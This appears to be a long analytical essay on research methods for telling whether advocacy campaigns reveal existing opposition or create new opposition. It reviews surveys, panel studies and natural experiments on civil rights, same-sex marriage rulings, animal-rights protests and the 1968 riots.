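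The historian Thomas Sugrue rejects the wider story. In Metro Times' *Thomas J. Sugrue*, an interview about his history of postwar Detroit, he says he found more than 200 incidents in which white residents picketed, broke windows, set fires or attacked the first Black families to move into a neighbourhood. Mid-century Detroit also had more than 200 homeowners' associations, most of which existed to keep Black families out. In 1942, white crowds attacked Black families moving into a public housing project. Residents also resisted through politics, supporting conservatives such as Albert Cobo, the city's mayor in the 1950s. All this happened well before the Black Panthers, the group blamed in the popular story.

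Sugrue adds in *Racial Romanticism* that studies of Chicago, Philadelphia, Oakland and other cities describe similar resistance. Even in 1964, when King was at the height of his popularity, most northern whites thought civil rights activists were pushing too far and too fast.

Most of this was voiced opposition, and some of it was violent. It went unnoticed nationally because it was local, and Sugrue had to piece it together from the Black press and the records of city agencies and civil rights organisations. Anyone who had relied on national newspapers to measure opposition before the campaign would have missed it and counted much of the later opposition as new.

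But a lot of opposition in 1950 does not rule out new opposition created in 1968. Two hundred incidents over about twenty years are also weak evidence of how many residents objected or whether their number was growing. Sugrue accepts that Black radicals sometimes alienated whites, that this did serious political damage, and that affirmative action alienated some whites too. His evidence undermines the claim that militancy turned a friendly public hostile, but militancy may still have made a largely unfriendly public somewhat more hostile.

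### An old polling question and the Democrats' losses in the South

Polls can sometimes supply the numbers that archives lack, if pollsters asked the right question early enough. *Why Did the Democrats Lose the South?* (Kuziemko and Washington, 2018) uses a Gallup question, first asked in 1958, about whether Americans would vote for a well-qualified Black presidential candidate nominated by their own party. Gallup asked it nine times by 1972 in nearly the same words, and another national survey later took it up. The standard academic surveys had no consistent question about race from both before and after the civil rights laws of the mid-1960s.

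In the first polls, only about 10% of white southerners said they would vote for such a candidate, compared with just under 40% of whites elsewhere. Most white southerners were Democrats at the time. In June 1963, President Kennedy, a Democrat, proposed a law against segregation in places such as shops and restaurants. Between April and late June of that year, his approval fell 35 points among white southerners but hardly moved among other whites. The share of white southerners who thought the Democrats were the party more likely to push for integrated schools rose from 10% in 1960 to 45% in 1964.

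Between 1958 and 1980, the share of white southerners who called themselves Democrats fell 17 percentage points relative to other whites. Kuziemko and Washington found that people who said they would not vote for a Black president accounted for the entire decline, and that rising incomes explained almost none of it. Southerners with negative views of women, Catholics or Jews did not leave the party in unusual numbers in 1963, so the departures were not general among prejudiced voters.

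In 1958, nine in ten white southerners told Gallup's interviewers that they would not support a Black candidate. These voters were open about their views, but nobody had yet seen how many of them would leave the Democrats over race. Their opposition was latent in the sense of a settled readiness to oppose, which could be measured five years before Kennedy's speech gave them a reason to act on it.

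Over the same years, the share of white southerners who said they would vote for a Black president rose, and until about 1970 it rose at roughly the same rate as elsewhere. If the answers were honest, the Democrats' support for civil rights drove voters away without making white southerners more hostile to Black candidates. But white southerners may have become less willing to admit their views as those views became less respectable. Kuziemko and Washington cite a 1997 study in which Kuklinski, Cobb and Gilens used a method that conceals individual answers. They found white southerners significantly more conservative on race than other whites, whereas ordinary questions showed much smaller differences.

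Kuziemko and Washington dealt with this by using only answers from before spring 1963 to work out which kinds of people, by age, education, sex, state and size of town, had been most opposed to a Black president. They then looked at how people of those kinds behaved later, whatever they told pollsters, and the result held. This supports their explanation of who left the party, but it can't show whether racial opinion hardened, because it assigns people the views that similar people held earlier. The surveys also interviewed different people each time, so they can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

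### When there is no opinion to hide

Hidden opposition can be measured only if people already have a view, and in 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that on some subjects many do not. He examined interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions several times between 1956 and 1960. On questions such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people switched sides from one interview to the next with no apparent pattern. Converse concluded that they had no real opinion and had answered, more or less at random, because an interviewer had asked. He called these responses non-attitudes.

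If he was right, a survey about an unfamiliar cause may find opposition that did not exist before the interview. Anonymity doesn't solve this, and the list experiment may make it worse. Suppose 20% of people oppose a cause and say so, while another 30% have never thought about it. When an interviewer asks directly, the 30% say they don't know. The list has no "don't know" option, so they must either count the statement or leave it out. If half of them count it, the list experiment will estimate opposition at 35%, and the researcher will report 15 points of hidden opposition that came from people with nothing to hide. Surveys about sentience in AI systems face the same risk, since many respondents may be considering the subject for the first time.

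The order of questions can also affect the answers. In an experiment that Kuran describes in his book, interviewers asked white Americans for their opinion of Black people either before or after a question about affirmative action. When affirmative action came first, 46% described Black people as "irresponsible", compared with 23% when it came second. Perhaps the mention of affirmative action made people franker about a view they already held, or perhaps it annoyed some of them into a harsher judgement. The same doubt applies to a campaign, since it also raises a subject with people.

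The idea of latent opposition is still useful, but a single survey showing 35% opposed is not enough to establish it. The Gallup question is better evidence. "Don't know" answers were rare, so people seem to have had a view. Answers also correlated with views on other racial questions, such as school integration, which random answers would not. And opposition in 1958 and the years just after it predicted which kinds of people would later leave the party. A researcher who claims that opposition to some other cause was latent should be able to make a similar prediction before the campaign starts, then check whether the people it picked out are the ones who object. Repeating the interviews would at least show whether people give the same answer twice.

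For subjects that most people have never heard of, a survey could also directly test people's disposition to oppose them. Before an ordinance reached the ballot in a city like Miami, researchers could have described it to three random groups of residents, then given one group the best argument for it, another the best argument against it, and the third no argument. If 30% opposed the ordinance even after hearing the argument in favour, and 55% opposed it after hearing the argument against, about 30% of residents were probably latent opponents, such as a man whose religious convictions would have settled the matter. Another 25% could have gone either way, such as a woman whose view would have depended on whether she heard about it from her pastor or her daughter.

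The 30% depends on the argument the researchers chose, and a better one might have won over some of those people. A paragraph in a survey is also less persuasive than a daughter would be.

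## What changes when the same people are interviewed before and after?

Unlike Gallup's polls about a Black president, panel data come from interviewing the same people more than once, so they can show who moved. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 residents of a town whether they oppose a cause, and ask them again after a campaign:

| | Opposed after | Not opposed after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
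| Opposed before | 220 | 80 | 300 |
| Not opposed before | 80 | 620 | 700 |
| Total after | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Two separate polls would give only the totals, 30% opposed both times, and the campaign would seem to have had no effect. Interviewing the same people twice shows that 160 of them, about one in six, gave a different answer the second time. If the campaign caused all of these changes, it turned 80 people against its cause and won over another 80.

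Turnover on this scale is not unusual. Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, asked 1,378 Americans the same question in 2008, 2014 and 2016. Respondents could support full marriage rights, civil unions only, or neither. Between one interview and the next, 16 to 29% changed their answer, mostly towards more support but some towards less.

A change between separate polls can also come from people entering or leaving the group rather than changing their minds. Lee and Mutz point out that support among Americans aged 18 to 34 rose from 47% in 2006 to 71% in 2014. But half of the people in that age group had been replaced by then, so the rise doesn't show how many individuals changed their minds.

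A panel also measures the overall change more precisely. With two separate polls of 1,000 people, the margin of error on the change in the town would be about 4 points. With the panel it is about 2.5 points, because most people give the same answer twice and so add nothing to the uncertainty.

### Converts and people who became louder

If the researchers also ask what people have done about their views, they can separate new opponents from old ones who have become more active. Suppose they ask in both interviews whether the person has recently signed a petition, written to an official or attended a meeting against the cause. Before the campaign 60 people had, and afterwards 180 have. Separate polls would show opposition steady at 30% while activity tripled, and the obvious conclusion would be that the campaign only stirred up people who already objected. The panel allows the researchers to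 sort the 180 by their answers in the first interview:

- 50 opposed the cause and were already active.
- 100 opposed the cause but had done nothing about it.
- 30 did not oppose the cause.

So if nothing else was going on in the town, advocacy revealed existing opposition in 100 of the 130 newly active people and created it in the other 30. The panel also includes another 50 people who turned against the cause but took no action. They wouldn't show up at a council meeting, but they could affect a referendum.

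This sorting works only if people answered the first interview honestly. A man who hid his objection before the campaign and admits it afterwards moves from "not opposed" to "opposed" in the table, just as a convert does. Researchers using a panel can therefore mistake revealed opposition for created opposition. The list experiment would protect his privacy, but it gives only a group average, and researchers need each person's view. A private donation offer like the one Bursztyn and colleagues made in Pittsburgh would give individual answers, and researchers could repeat it after the campaign.

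### How a panel can mislead

Some of the movement in a turnover table comes from people who misread the question, press the wrong button or pick an answer at random. Suppose nobody in the town changes their mind, but everyone has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer in each interview. A supporter appears to join the opposition by answering correctly the first time and wrongly the second, and an opponent appears to join it by doing the reverse. Either way, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. The chance of appearing to leave the opposition is the same. So about 90 people would seem to join the opposition and about 90 would seem to leave it. An error rate of just under 9% could produce all the movement in the table above.

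Errors of this kind produce equal numbers of apparent changes in each direction, so when far more people move one way than the other, as in Lee and Mutz's panel, some of the change must be real. A third interview also helps separate error from real change. If a 10% error rate had produced all 90 apparent converts, only about a third of them would say they were opposed in the third interview, compared with about 90% if they had really changed their minds.

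People also drop out of panels, and the ones who leave may differ from the ones who stay. Suppose half of the town's 80 converts are so annoyed by the subject that they refuse the second interview, while only a tenth of everyone else refuses. The panel would then have 868 people, including 40 converts and 72 people who had stopped opposing the cause. Opposition would seem to have fallen by nearly 4 points when it had not changed. Weighting can make up for a shortage of young people or renters, but it can't do much about a shortage of annoyed people who are otherwise like everyone else.

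The first interview may also affect the second. Someone who told an interviewer last week that he had no objection may repeat himself to seem consistent, which would hide a real change. Or the question may have led him to read about a subject he had never considered. Researchers can check for this by interviewing some new people after the campaign. If 30% of the panel are opposed but 36% of the newcomers are, the repeated interviews, or people dropping out between them, may have distorted the result.

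The most serious limit of a panel in a single town is that it has no comparison group, so it can't show that the 80 converts would have stayed neutral without the campaign. A panel that covers several places can compare them, with all the difficulties of difference-in-differences. Alternatively, researchers can compare panel members whose circumstances changed with those whose circumstances did not.

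Lee and Mutz used a method called fixed effects, which compares each person's answers with their own answers eight years earlier rather than with other people's. It also subtracts any change shared by everyone between interviews. They concluded that knowing a gay friend or relative, becoming less religious and gaining education all increased support for same-sex marriage. The method can still go wrong if something else changed in a person's life at the same time. Lee and Mutz note that gay people may come out to those they expect to be accepting, in which case the softer attitude may come before the contact. They checked for this reversal and found little sign of it.

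### Iowa before and after the ruling

On 3 April 2009, the Iowa Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the state had to let same-sex couples marry. Only about one in four Iowans supported same-sex marriage at the time. If unpopular court rulings turn people against a minority, this one should have done so.

For *The legalization of same-sex marriage in a state is a signal* (2014), Kreitzer, Hamilton and Tolbert interviewed the same Iowans by telephone about legal same-sex marriage days before the decision and again days after it. The sample was 503 registered voters, according to Pacific Standard's *If It's Good Enough for the Supreme Court…*. In the second interview, the researchers also asked whether the state should amend its constitution to overturn the ruling.

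They found that, with other factors held constant, support for same-sex marriage rose by 6.5 points among people with gay friends or relatives, 4.4 points among people aged 18 to 25 and 3.4 points among people who were not evangelicals. Democrats, educated people and the non-religious were also more likely to switch from opposing it to favouring it. The most committed social conservatives did not change their views. Bishin and colleagues count the study among the evidence that opinion did not turn against gay rights, even though Iowans voted three of the judges out of office in 2010.

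The short interval partly substitutes for a comparison group, because little else can change a state's opinion in a few days. No couple had yet married under the ruling, so people could only be reacting to the announcement. But the short interval also means the study can't measure opinion a year later. Support in Iowa had reached nearly 50% by November 2013, but that figure comes from a later poll, and support was rising nationally too.

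The sample is also small for the groups in question. If one respondent in ten was aged 18 to 25, that group had about 50 people, and 4.4 points is about two of them. The survey also had little chance of detecting conversions to opposition. Only about 125 of the 503 respondents can have favoured marriage to begin with, so if the ruling had turned one in twenty of them against marriage, only about six people would have switched. The survey is much better evidence that the ruling did not cause a large loss of support than that it created no opponents.

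It's also unclear whether the people who moved had changed their minds. In *Does Policy Adoption Change Opinions on Minority Rights?* (2014), Kreitzer and colleagues write that new social norms pressured some respondents to modify their "expressed attitudes". They offer two explanations: people felt pressure to conform, or the ruling tipped over those who were already close to accepting same-sex marriage. If it was pressure, some of the new supporters may have still objected in private. A telephone interview would count them as converts, though by then they were latent opponents.

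### States that legalised marriage in 2012 and 2013

In *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization*, Flores and Barclay also used a panel to look for the three paths they thought support might take after a new law. The panel came from the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey of voters, which interviewed people around the 2012 presidential election and some of them again in July 2013. Between the interviews, several states legalised same-sex marriage and the US Supreme Court issued two rulings in its favour. Unlike the Iowa study, the panel included people living in states where the law had not changed.

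*Extending marriage to same-sex couples has generated more support for LGBT rights* (2016), a press release from the Williams Institute, where Flores worked, gives the main result. In states that legalised same-sex marriage between November 2012 and July 2013, 47% of initially opposed residents changed their minds, compared with 24% in states where it was still not legal.

Without the second figure, a researcher might have attributed all 47% to the law. But some of the changes in both groups of states probably came from errors in people's answers. In the imaginary town where nobody changes their mind and one answer in ten is wrong, about 340 people say they are opposed in the first interview, and 90 of them, or 26%, give a different answer in the second.

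Error could also explain part of the difference between the two groups of states, because where a cause is popular, a larger share of its apparent opponents are supporters who answered wrongly. With the same 10% error rate, 20% of apparent opponents would seem to change their minds in a state where 450 people in 1,000 are truly opposed, compared with 41% in a state where only 150 are. The real states are unlikely to have differed that much, so error probably leaves much of the 23-point gap unexplained.

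The states that legalised also tended to be places where opinion was already favourable, and opponents there may have been softening faster even without the law. Flores and Barclay think two of their models fit best, one in which a law reflects a change already under way and one in which it lends the policy legitimacy. The first would mean the law itself had little effect.

Both percentages describe people who left the opposition. A backlash would show up among people who had favoured marriage and then turned against it. The press release gives no figure for them, although Flores and Barclay report "minimal indication of backlash or polarization" overall. The Williams Institute's *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016) describes this as "no large or long-lasting negative reaction" among the general public. The panel is better evidence that there was no large reaction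 than that there was no long-lasting one, because the second interviews took place at most eight months after the earliest of these laws and only weeks after the Supreme Court rulings.

Drop-out is also a problem. According to ANES's *2013 Internet Recontact Study* (2013), the follow-up collected 1,563 completed interviews, and the organisers invited only people who had finished every earlier round online. They expected an overall response rate of 1 or 2%. People who keep agreeing to answer political surveys are probably more interested in politics than most. If that makes them harder to sway, the panel understates changes of opinion in both directions. The bias would favour one side if, for example, people angered by the new laws were especially likely to refuse.

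Another panel study, *Do Popular Votes on Rights Create Animosity Toward Minorities?*, found that religious people in states that put same-sex marriage to a popular vote felt less warmly towards gay men and lesbians after the campaign, whatever the result. This doesn't necessarily contradict Flores and Barclay, who studied the whole public. Voters in a referendum also hear months of argument from both sides, and the hostility may have come from the case against gay marriage rather than the case for it. If so, the campaign created hostility, and advocates for marriage who forced the vote would share some responsibility for it. But the hostility would not be a backlash in Bishin and colleagues' sense, because organised opponents would have led it.

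### Activism and meat in Britain

The most discouraging panel result on animal advocacy comes from Bryant Research, a British research company that surveyed 1,500 people in the UK three times over a year. It asked how often they ate animal products and what advocacy they had encountered, including online media about the harms of animal products, billboards, street activism and challenges such as Veganuary, when people try a vegan diet for January. The company's own analysis found that people who had seen more billboards and activism ate more animal products and, oddly, that people who were more motivated to cut down on meat ended up eating more of it.

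Winslow and Mathur (2025) reanalysed the data in *A Primer in Causal Inference* because they thought the original method had mixed up causes and effects. With a single round of interviews, researchers can't tell whether activism affected people's diets or whether people with certain diets noticed activists more. A second round lets them measure activism before diet, but they still have to decide which other traits to hold constant. Suppose motivation to eat less meat is measured in the same interview as exposure to activism. If motivated people seek out activists, researchers need to hold motivation constant. But if activists motivate people, holding it constant removes part of activism's effect.

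A third round of interviews solves this by adding a measurement from before the activism, which later exposure can't have affected. Winslow and Mathur took people's characteristics and diets from the first interview, their exposure from the second and their diets again from the third. They ran 30 separate models of this kind, each for one influence and one outcome.

The odd result about motivation reversed, and motivated people now ate animal products about four fewer times a month. The result for billboards and activism held, with people exposed to them eating animal products about three more times a month, or roughly one extra day's worth. When Winslow and Mathur analyzed billboards and activism separately, each was still associated with higher consumption.

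Exposure to activism was not random, though, so the result depends on having measured everything that affects both exposure and consumption of animal products. Suppose that 60% of people who encounter activists eat out often, compared with 30% of those who don't, and that people who eat out often eat animal products ten more times a month. Those who encounter activists would then eat animal products three more times a month on average (0.3 × 10), even if activism had no effect.

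Winslow and Mathur's sensitivity analysis suggests that a "moderate (but not extreme)" amount of such unmeasured influence could overturn some of their findings, though they think the estimates are probably at least in the right direction. They say this about their results in general, not about activism specifically. It seems to me less reassuring for the activism finding, because town-centre life could plausibly affect both how many activists people meet and how often they eat burgers.

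Three rounds also leave a gap of months between the first interview and the second. One reader pointed out in the comments that the first interview can't include changes in a person's life during that gap. Someone might take a job in the city centre, walk past more activists and eat out more. Winslow accepted this limitation. The number of models matters too, because 30 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce one or two significant results by chance even if nothing had any effect.

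When Winslow and Mathur published their re-analysis in April 2025, the finding rested on this one survey. They asked other researchers to test whether it could be repeated and to find out what participants had understood by "activism". Participants reported their own diets, and some dropped out between rounds. Eating more meat is also not the same as opposing the cause, since someone might eat a burger out of defiance after arguing with a protester and still vote to ban battery cages.

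### The 2023 Grand National

A panel survey conducted around a single protest comes closer to measuring opposition. On 15 April 2023, members of the British group Animal Rising went onto the racecourse at the Grand National, the country's biggest horse race, and delayed the start. More than 400 media articles mentioned the group in a single day. Faunalytics' *Effects Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* reports that Rogers, Özden and colleagues at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, surveyed 1,997 people before the race and 1,720 after it.

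Almost everyone in Britain could have heard about the protest, so the researchers had no untouched region to compare and instead compared people by how much they had heard. The more people had heard about the protest or the group, the less they agreed that society's relationship with animals is broken or that society needs to change how it treats animals used for entertainment. People who had heard about the protest also tended to have more negative attitudes towards vegans. But people who had heard more said they had thought more about animal welfare, and donations and sign-ups to Animal Rising rose sharply.

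Rogers and colleagues found that the negative effects were limited to people whose views of animal causes were already quite unfavourable. People with very favourable views became more favourable, but there were far fewer of them, so the average moved against the protesters. This result is hard to classify as either created or revealed opposition, because the protest seems to have made existing opponents more hostile. A yes-or-no turnover table would miss that change, since those people would stay in the same cell. The difference between the two groups came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming.

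How much people heard was not random either. Those who already found animal activists irritating may have paid more attention to the story, or watched channels that covered it critically. The researchers partly addressed this with an experiment in which 4,757 people read short descriptions of various protests, including the rescue of sheep from farms and blockades of fast-food drive-throughs. Reading about disruptive protests also made attitudes more negative, at least immediately afterwards.

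Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* reports that six months later, among 1,356 people surveyed, there was no longer a strong link between knowing about the protest and holding less favourable views of animal causes. Even people who had reacted badly at first showed no visible effect. These results rule out a backlash in Bishin and colleagues' sense.

The link could have faded for other reasons. The last survey had about a third fewer respondents than the first, and if the angriest people were the most likely to stop answering, opposition would seem to die down even if it hadn't. The comparison would also miss any opposition that spread from people who followed the story to people who had not, for instance through complaints over the summer.

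The researchers also surveyed a separate sample of 1,441 people after six months and compared their answers with those of the sample surveyed before the race. Views had become more favourable to animals overall. Social Change Lab's *Short and long-term effects of disruptive animal rights protest* suggests that anger at the protesters may have faded while their message stayed with people, but it warns that something unrelated to Animal Rising could have caused the shift. Because the two samples were made up of different people, the comparison can't show who had become more sympathetic, or whether any of them had been angry in April.

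## What do natural experiments on court rulings and protests find?

Rogers and colleagues compared people who had heard a lot about the Grand National protest with people who had heard little, and the two groups may have differed before the race. A natural experiment avoids this problem by using an event outside the researcher's control that exposes some people and not others almost at random. The UN's lottery did this by setting the order in which governments were reviewed. A court ruling can do it when it comes partway through a survey, so that some people answer before it and others after. The weather can do it by affecting which towns have protests.

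Suppose a polling company interviews 50 randomly chosen people a day throughout June, and on the 15th a court unexpectedly legalises same-sex marriage. Opposition to same-sex marriage is 30% among the 700 people interviewed in the two weeks before the ruling and 36% among the 700 interviewed in the two weeks after it. Nobody's interview date depended on the ruling, so the ruling is the most likely cause of the 6-point rise. Political scientists call this an "unexpected event during survey" design.

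The design assumes that the two groups would have given the same answers if the court had not ruled. That assumption fails if interviewers reach the easiest people first and the reluctant ones in late June, if something else shifts opinion in the same two weeks, or if residents expected the ruling and reacted in May. Even when it holds, the design measures change over only a few weeks, whereas backlash in the strict sense has to last.

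### Invented news from Oregon

Bishin, Hayes and colleagues combined a survey-timing design with a randomised experiment. Over twelve days, they recruited 2,402 people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read one of four invented news stories, assigned at random. In one, a court in Oregon legalised same-sex marriage, and in another the state legislature did. A third described a gay pride parade, which involved no change in the law. The fourth was about gun control and served as the comparison.

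Readers then rated gay men and lesbians on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cool) to 100 (very warm), and said whether they supported same-sex marriage and how much the issue mattered to them. If people resent judges who overrule voters, the court story should have produced colder ratings than the legislature story. If the mere visibility of gay people provokes hostility, the parade story should also have lowered ratings.

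Bishin and colleagues found no evidence of backlash from any of the stories, even among the people who seemed most likely to object, including evangelical Christians, people dissatisfied with the country's direction and people who strongly favour social hierarchy.

Random assignment makes the four groups alike on average, so the comparison doesn't depend on parallel trends. But the experiment assumes that reading a short article resembles living through the event. In *Should we fear opinion backlash on gay marriage*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2013) acknowledged that someone in Georgia may not feel threatened by a law in Oregon, so they turned to real events. After the Supreme Court heard arguments in two gay-rights cases in 2013, they gave the gun-control story to a new sample, so the main difference from the earlier comparison group was the date. The public as a whole seemed to have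 become warmer towards gay people.

They repeated the exercise in the days after the rulings, in June 2013. The Court had struck down most of the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages, and its decision in the other case allowed same-sex couples in California to marry. Opinion on same-sex marriage, the intensity of people's feelings about it and their warmth towards gay people had not changed.

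This second comparison is weaker than the experiment because Mechanical Turk workers choose their own tasks, so those who took a survey just after the rulings may have differed from those who took it earlier. Mechanical Turk workers also tend to be younger and more liberal than other Americans. Bishin and colleagues therefore checked large national surveys too, and concluded that neither an unrepresentative sample nor a backlash limited to an issue's early years could explain their results.

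### How large a backlash could the experiment have missed?

With 2,402 people and four stories, each group had about 600 people. Americans' thermometer ratings of gay people typically have a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, so a story would have had to lower the average rating by 4 or 5 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. On a yes-or-no question about same-sex marriage, with about 70% in favour, support would have had to fall by about 7 percentage points.

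A change has to be larger to be detected in a smaller group. If one respondent in six was an evangelical, about 100 evangelicals read each story, and their average rating would have had to fall by 10 to 12 points to be detected reliably. A 6-point fall would have gone undetected more often than not.

The experiment is good evidence against a large backlash among the general public. It is weaker evidence about evangelicals, and it can't rule out a small amount of created opposition. It would probably have missed a 3-point fall in support, equivalent to about seven million American adults in 2013. *Testing Backlash* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2013), an early version of the research, described backlash as "modest" and no different for courts and legislatures, while the published article reports no evidence of backlash. The earlier wording suggests that at least some of the estimates may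 have been slightly negative.

A national average can also hide changes in particular states. Thirty-five states and Washington, D.C. allowed same-sex marriage before the Supreme Court extended it nationwide in June 2015. According to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*, the psychologist Eric Hehman and colleagues found that anti-gay bias declined more sharply in states that had passed legislation locally. In the other 15 states, Inverse reports, bias had been falling before the federal ruling and rose after it. Hehman suspects that people there saw the ruling as a threat to their values, but says the data cannot explain the increase. He also suspects that the increase has since levelled off or reversed.

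Surveys in Nebraska, where same-sex couples could not marry until the 2015 ruling, seem to contradict this. *Backlash or a Positive Response* compares residents' answers from before and after the decision and reports significantly higher support for same-sex marriage afterwards. Both findings could be right, since a person can feel colder towards gay people while accepting that the law on marriage is settled. But the Nebraska surveys have no comparison state, and support was rising across the country anyway.

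### What Americans thought other Americans thought

*The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, by the psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck, also examines the 2015 ruling, *Obergefell v. Hodges*. It separates people's own opinions from their perceptions of what everyone else thinks, which most surveys don't do. Their research group surveyed the same 1,063 people five times between March 2015 and late July, four weeks after the decision. Personal opinions stayed stable while perceptions of other Americans' views changed, according to *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, a Behavioral Scientist article by members of the group. This happened regardless of political ideology, according to Princeton SPIA's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017).

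People seem to have treated the ruling as evidence of public opinion, although only nine judges decided it. In Kuran's theory, that could reduce voiced opposition without changing private opposition. But Tankard and Paluck measured people's beliefs about others' views, not whether opponents spoke up less often.

The researchers had also run a controlled experiment before the decision. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms* reports that more than 1,600 people each read an article predicting a Court ruling either for or against same-sex marriage. Those who read the favourable prediction thought public support was higher. They also reported more support for same-sex marriage themselves and more favourable attitudes to gay people.

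Personal attitudes changed in the experiment but not after the real ruling. One possible reason is that the experiment compared favourable news with unfavourable news, so some of the gap may have come from the unfavourable article lowering support. Participants also answered soon after reading, and a short-lived change would not appear in a survey weeks later. Or people may have expected the ruling long before June, and if their opinions had adjusted by March, when the first survey took place, the panel would have missed the change.

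The panel has no comparison group because the ruling applied to the whole country. Repeated surveys partly make up for this, since a slow national trend could more easily explain a difference between two distant dates than a sudden change after 26 June.

### Israelis interviewed before and after the ruling

The clearest result pointing to backlash comes from Israel, where the European Social Survey was interviewing people between May and December 2015. The US Supreme Court decided *Obergefell* during the fieldwork. Turnbull-Dugarte (2020), in *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges*, compared the 218 people interviewed in the 30 days before the ruling with the 429 interviewed from the day of the ruling until 30 days later.

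The survey asked whether gay men and lesbians "should be free to live their own life as they wish". Agreement fell from 68% before the ruling to 61% after it, with age, sex, income, education and political views held constant. This fall is not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.08). Among women, agreement fell by 21 points, from about 78% to 57%. Among men, it rose from 59% to 66%, which could be due to chance.

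Turnbull-Dugarte calls this anticipatory backlash, in which people react against a change abroad because they fear it will reach them. Israel did not perform same-sex marriages, and religious authorities controlled marriage there. This may help explain the contrast with Tankard and Paluck's panel. Americans could take the ruling as evidence of what other Americans thought, but it gave Israelis no information about other Israelis, so they may have felt the threat without any pressure to conform.

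But several things could bias the comparison. Nearly twice as many people answered in the second month as in the first, so interviewers may have been working in different neighbourhoods. Ramadan ran from mid-June to mid-July that year, mostly after the ruling, and may have affected the answers of Muslim citizens. Tel Aviv holds its Pride parade in June, so some of the earlier group may have just seen favourable coverage of gay people. The fatal stabbing at Jerusalem's Pride march could not have affected the comparison, because it happened at the end of July, a few days after the period Turnbull-Dugarte studied.

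Turnbull-Dugarte found that the groups before and after the ruling were similar in the characteristics the study compared. Views on immigration, economic redistribution and the state of the economy did not change, which suggests that the later group was not simply more conservative or gloomier in general. Turnbull-Dugarte also repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time replacing the date of the ruling with a random one, and most of these dates produced smaller effects than the real date.

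Other checks are less reassuring than the paper suggests. One used a made-up ruling date halfway through the interviews held before the real ruling, and the estimated fall in acceptance was almost as large as the real one (0.29 against 0.34 in the model's units). That estimate was too imprecise to show whether acceptance was already falling or stable. When the analysis used all five possible answers instead of splitting them into agreeing and not agreeing, the fall in the whole sample was no longer significant in an ordinary regression. A method that focuses on a jump at the date of the ruling showed almost no effect in the whole sample.

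The imaginary ruling is uninformative about women, since their acceptance was, if anything, rising beforehand, but the result for women survived the other tests. Before the real ruling, the women in this survey were about 19 points more accepting than the men. This is surprising because Turnbull-Dugarte expected women to react more strongly on the grounds that women in religious societies tend to be more conservative than men. About 125 women probably answered in that period, and if they happened to be unusually tolerant, some of the later fall in women's acceptance would be a return to normal.

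The estimate also counts everybody interviewed after the ruling as exposed to it, whether or not they had heard the news. Many probably had, since Google searches in Israel for same-sex marriage rose sharply on the day of the ruling. If only half had heard, the ruling must have changed the answers of about 42% of the women who knew about it, which is a large effect for a foreign court's decision.

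### Protest and rain in 1968

Courts don't usually time their rulings around opinion surveys, but protesters often choose their locations carefully. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) began by comparing counties near Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 with similar counties farther away. A county counted as exposed if a protest with at least ten participants or arrests, depending on the data source, took place within 100 miles in the two years before a presidential election. The outcome was the Democratic vote share, since Democrats had become the party of civil rights.

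In counties that were at least 90% white, where the results mostly reflected white voters, nearby nonviolent protests raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 percentage points. Protests where protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

Wasow's explanation is that protesters' tactics shaped newspaper coverage. Among 3,213 articles about randomly selected protests, the word "march" was about two and a half times as common in stories about nonviolent events, and "shot" was about three times as common in stories about violent ones. Public concerns followed a similar pattern. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, a period of mass nonviolent protest. In August 1967, after a summer of riots, 41% named crime, riots and similar problems.

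But riots may have broken out in places where white voters were already turning towards the Republicans. To deal with this, Wasow studied the 137 violent protests that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968. People are less likely to gather in the street when it rains, and where it rained that week was unrelated to local politics. Rain can therefore serve as an instrument, meaning something that affects whether people are exposed to a protest but affects their votes in no other way.

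An example with invented numbers shows the method. Suppose 60% of dry counties were near a riot, compared with 40% of rainy ones. In November, the Democrats won 42.0% of the vote in the dry counties and 43.2% in the rainy ones. Dry weather therefore put 20 more counties per hundred near a riot and lowered the Democratic vote by 1.2 points on average. If riots account for the whole difference, being near one lowered a county's Democratic vote by 1.2 ÷ 0.20, or 6 points.

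Wasow's own estimate, from counties that were at least 90% white, was a loss of 5.6 to 7.9 points. An ordinary comparison for the same month gave a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points. Wasow could not use rain to study nonviolent protest because the data include only 18 such events by Black protesters in the four weeks after the assassination. The estimate that nonviolent protest helped the Democrats therefore depends on comparisons between counties.

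### Does rain affect votes in other ways?

Dividing by 0.20 magnifies any mistake. If 0.8 of the 1.2 points in the example came from some other effect of rain, riots would account for only 0.4 points, and the loss per exposed county would be 2 points instead of 6. A small hidden effect of the weather could explain why an estimate that uses rain is several times larger than an ordinary one. The ordinary estimate may also be too small, or riots may have hurt the Democrats more in places where the weather determined whether riots happened.

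Mellon argues in *Rain, rain, go away* that weather is generally a suspect instrument. Researchers have used rain to study the effects of many different things, and each study assumes that rain affects its outcome only through the one thing it examines, so they can't all be right. Mellon reviewed 289 studies and found 194 possible violations of this assumption. An earlier version, quoted in *Piranhas in the rain* (2020), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, counted 137.

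Rain in April 1968 could have affected farmers, for instance. If a dry spring hurt their incomes, some may have voted in November against the Democrats, who held the White House, and the estimate would have wrongly included their votes as an effect of the riots. Dry weather may also have brought more people to peaceful memorials for King. If those memorials helped the Democrats, as Wasow's other results suggest, the riots hurt the party more than estimated.

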